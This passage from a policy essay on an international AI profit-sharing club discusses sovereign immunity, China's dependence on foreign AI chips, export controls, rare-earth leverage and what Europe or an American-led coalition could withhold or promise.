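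If the government refused to pay, courts would be little help. Under sovereign immunity, one country's courts generally can't judge another state's governmental acts or seize its public property. Most countries make an exception for commercial activity, so a state-owned company that sold AI in Germany would have little more protection than a private one. A defence ministry's laboratory and its computers would usually be immune.

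A state can waive its immunity in a contract, but collecting a debt from it may still take years. Argentina accepted the authority of New York's courts when it sold bonds there, then defaulted on them in 2001. In 2012 one of its creditors persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy training ship. An international tribunal ordered Ghana to release it, because warships are immune. Argentina did not settle with that creditor until 2016. A sharing fund with a claim against China or the United States would be much less likely than that creditor to pressure the debtor into paying.

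Immunity doesn't protect a state from a refusal to trade. The Netherlands, for example, can stop selling chipmaking machines to a foreign army's suppliers without a court's permission. That leaves chip access as the main way to put pressure on a state programme in a rival bloc.

Trager and colleagues left military and intelligence AI out of their certification plan, partly because arms control tends to be slow and often fails. Private companies were also doing most of the leading work. Trager and colleagues cited estimates that American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022 and the US government about $3 billion. They hoped that experience with civilian rules would make military ones easier to write later.

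That choice was reasonable for a safety scheme, but it would leave a large loophole in a sharing scheme. A government that hosted the winner could save $250 billion a year by bringing the company's best models under its defence ministry and declaring them exempt. The club could partly close the loophole by basing the duty on how people use a system instead of who built it. The duty would then apply to a state programme's AI if it ran hospitals or designed products for sale.

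O'Keefe acknowledged a similar weakness in Chips for Peace, which he thought would work best if private companies did most of the development. Governments might find it harder to regulate their own projects, and they might be lenient with national champions for security reasons. Paying would probably be harder still, because a government that owned the winning developer would have to give up its own money instead of passing on what it had taxed from a private company.

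A government could take control of a leading AI company much more quickly than it could build a programme from nothing. America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and few governments could match that. The club should therefore require the duty to share to survive a change of owner, although a government that has just nationalised a company can also change the law that enforces the duty.

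### How much does China depend on foreign computing?

Chinese companies already supply much of China's AI chip market. Huawei's Eric Xu says the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), and some analysts expect domestic chips to take 90% of the market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). But China is short of chips, so even a large share of its market doesn't provide much computing power.

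*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, and half that of a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Huawei's total output therefore provides roughly 1/25 of the computing power of Nvidia's.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) also found from satellite pictures that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

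China makes up part of the shortage from abroad, through three main routes.

Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in one quarter would pay for 80,000 H200s at $30,000 each. An H200 is about twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip, so those imports provided roughly a tenth as much computing power as Huawei's production for the whole year. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chips, and buyers had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

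Smuggling could explain why China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large and covers only one route. By November 2026 a rack of Nvidia's B300s cost $2.8 million on the black market, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

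Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Stanciuc reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) that an American agency began mapping how they did so in August. Downing reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to keep a 51% quota for customers from outside China. The American rule of November 2026 then required licences for the chips in data centres with large Chinese tenants.

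*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, tries to estimate what closing these routes would do. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese companies, including what they rent, under two scenarios. In one, Chinese companies can rent through the big American cloud providers. In the other, the US government enforces its limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

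| American policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group estimated that strict enforcement would double the American lead over China in computing in 2027, from six times to 12 times. If the American total is about the same either way, roughly half the computing available to Chinese companies would come through routes that enforcement would close. The ability to close those routes would give the United States a lot of leverage, at least for a year or two.

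### The gap between the models is smaller

American models are not seven times better, however. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months, while Brookings, a Washington think tank, put it at several months or more. A Stanford University study concluded that China had "nearly erased any U.S. lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. That can be consistent with a lead of several months, because the study also looked at research and citations, and a developer six months behind can still come close on many tests.

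Chinese labs have kept up partly by training their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the US government and American labs moved against distillation, smuggling and foreign rentals in the same month. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

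A national project could also partly make up for a shortage of chips by pooling those the country has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Google had only about 15% of the world's advanced computing and the Chinese lab DeepSeek barely 1%. If the United States had seven times as much computing as China and its largest developer used a fifth of it, a single Chinese project with half of China's computing would have more than a third as much as that developer.

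This makes a state programme harder to constrain than one would expect from the national figures. If China lost half its computing, private companies would probably lose theirs first. A project that had been using a tenth of the original total would need only a fifth of what was left.

### Do controls slow China down or help it catch up?

Anthropic argued in 2026 that tighter controls on computing could help democracies establish a commanding lead by 2028. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Chinese labs, but Rhodium Group's estimates for 2027 are consistent with it. Money is another constraint. Brookings noted that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

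Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia when the controls began, has argued instead that they push China to replace American chips sooner. There is good evidence that this replacement is happening. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon are taking the business Nvidia is losing. Huawei has also brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months, according to Peddie.

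It is less clear that the controls caused all of this, because China's government has held back purchases even of the chips the United States was willing to sell. Replacing Nvidia inside China is also much easier than matching its chips. Somala and Bye expected Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, mainly because its manufacturer can't buy the best lithography machines and China probably won't make its own before then.

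Both arguments could be right at different times. The controls seem to be slowing Chinese developers now, but they also give China a stronger reason to build a chip industry that would eventually make the controls useless. Rhodium Group's 2030 estimates under strict enforcement range from 5 to 17 times, depending almost entirely on how fast Chinese production grows. O'Keefe accepted that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China joined. A sharing club that wanted to use chips as leverage over China would therefore need to do so within a few years.

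### China is already paying the penalty

But the club would have trouble using even the leverage it has. A penalty gives an outsider a reason to join only if joining ends the penalty. As with rented computing, a promise to share profits would not lift the American restrictions, so China would face the same shortage whether or not it signed. China's exclusion loss in the joining condition set out earlier would therefore be close to zero.

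The club would have to offer to restore access to chips, as Belfield suggested doing in return for meeting safety standards. An American government that considers the chips a military danger is unlikely to agree. The offer might not tempt China's leaders much either, since they want their companies to buy Chinese chips.

Money might appeal to them more. If every possible winner had joined and the fund paid everyone the same amount, China, with about 17% of the world's people, would expect to receive about $43 billion of the $250 billion each year. If it had a 20% chance of hosting the winner, it would expect to pay $50 billion, so joining would cost it only about $7 billion a year on average. If its chance were below 17%, it would expect to receive more than it paid.

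This is a better bargain than the chip threat could produce, but it has two large problems. Most of the money would probably come from American companies, and it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to send China $43 billion a year. If a Chinese developer won, China would have to pay in $207 billion more than it received, and little would stop it from refusing.

### Rare earths

China can also apply pressure through rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. It refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the magnets of electric cars and missiles. Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week that May because it was short of magnets.

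In October 2025 China added five more metals to its export controls and, for the first time, claimed control over goods that other countries make with Chinese rare earths. A foreign product could need a Chinese licence if those materials made up 0.1% or more of its value, and officials would review uses in advanced chips case by case. The United States has long treated foreign chips made with American tools in much the same way.

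China paused the October rules for a year after Xi and Trump met in South Korea, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The United States in turn paused for a year a new rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. So within about a month of announcing its controls, China had helped win a relaxation of American ones.

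On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027. It has also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China announced that extension five days after the American rule on rented computing took effect, which suggests it did not want to retaliate immediately. But it still requires licences for the first seven rare earths and bans sales to American military users.

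Rhodium Group expected worry about retaliation to help keep the United States from fully enforcing its controls, even though Washington considers them vital to national security. A sharing club would have less at stake and more members that retaliation could deter. Germany's carmakers need Chinese magnets, and even ASML's machines contain rare-earth magnets. The German public, meanwhile, would receive only about 1% of a fund that paid everyone in the world equally.

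China's leverage should fade as other countries open mines and refineries, but that takes years. Until then, a club that threatened China's chip supply would first need stockpiles of magnets, and probably an agreement to share them with any member China singled out.

### What could a club without the United States withhold?

The United States, which has most of the leading developers, may be the club's hardest target. In May 2025 it also had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to the Carnegie Endowment. If it refused to join, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could still deny American developers access to customers and parts of the chip supply chain, both of which they need.

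As in the earlier example, losing the European market alone would cost the winner more than paying the duty. Adding China to the club would not help much, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there and have no Chinese sales to lose.

American retaliation could easily cost Europe more than it gained. The EU sold about $575 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If the 100% tariff Trump has threatened over digital taxes halved those sales, European exporters would lose roughly $290 billion in sales. A $45 billion levy on the winner would cover the loss only if they replaced about 85% of those lost sales elsewhere. If the levy went into a fund that paid everyone in the world equally, Europeans would get about $2.5 billion of it.

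Blocking exports of Dutch lithography machines would be a more dramatic threat, but a clumsy one. ASML sells the machines to chipmakers, mostly in Asia, that each supply many companies. To put pressure on one American developer, the Netherlands would have to make each chipmaker promise not to supply it. TSMC would then have to choose between buying ASML's machines and supplying its biggest customers, most of which are American.

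The timing also favours the United States. By withholding the American-made light sources in ASML's best machines, it could hold up those machines long before a Dutch refusal reduced the supply of chips. This would hurt American developers too, which gives the Dutch some protection. But the United States could also cut off European access to its AI models, as it briefly did in June to foreign users of Anthropic's best models, and most European governments depend on the United States for their defence.

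A small levy looks more realistic than a ban. At a tenth of the Windfall Clause's rates, the EU's levy on the winner would raise about $4.5 billion a year. That is not much more than five European countries already collect from digital services taxes, which they have kept despite years of American threats. If AI began to damage their tax revenue, the governments could raise the rate, and their voters would then be more willing to accept a trade war.

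### What could an American-led club promise to share?

A club led by the United States would have strong leverage over almost everyone except the United States. The other members would have to rely on American promises, and most American plans for such a group aim to supply computing or win a race. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, argued that America should export its advanced computing, but not to China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, urged democracies to pull ahead in building data centres while they still could. A country that buys chips from such a coalition gets useful equipment but no claim on the profits of OpenAI or Google.

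A promise to pay out $250 billion a year would be hard to believe. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, and a later Congress can override it at home with an ordinary law. The United States closed its main foreign aid agency in 2025 and left the World Health Organization in January 2026. It also helped negotiate the global minimum tax, then secured an exemption from much of it.

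Other members should give more weight to whatever they receive before there is a windfall. The United States could make several offers of this kind:

- *Computing power.* If American companies reserved 1% of their $670 billion of spending in 2026 for poorer members, it would come to $6.7 billion. Data centres in those countries would be safer for the recipients than accounts on American ones, though the United States could still refuse to supply new chips.
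- *Shares.* The fund could take the stakes in developers discussed earlier. The American government could stop the dividends, but it would have to do so openly and against its own companies' shareholders.
- *Downloadable models.* Nobody can take back a model that a Kenyan hospital runs on its own computers. The United States would probably offer only models that it considered safe in anyone's hands, which might exclude the most valuable ones.
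- *Votes.* O'Keefe suggested procedures to restrain the unilateral impulses of the more powerful members. Members could, for example, have to agree before the club cut anyone off.

Giving partners votes would be the biggest concession. The United States wrote its November rule alone and applied it to data centres worldwide. Its partners have some influence, since Morrison Foerster noted that the government dropped the earlier Diffusion Framework amid protests from them and from industry, but they can't count on protests working next time.

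Competition with China may do more to improve the American offer than any rule of the club. Chinese models are spreading quickly because they are cheap and often free to download. Even data centres full of American chips serve them (Bresnick, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, 2026). A government in Nairobi can compare a Chinese model available today with an American promise of money in ten years, and ask Washington for a better offer. It should probably also keep a copy of the Chinese model, because a Chinese developer that took the lead might stop releasing its best models for free.
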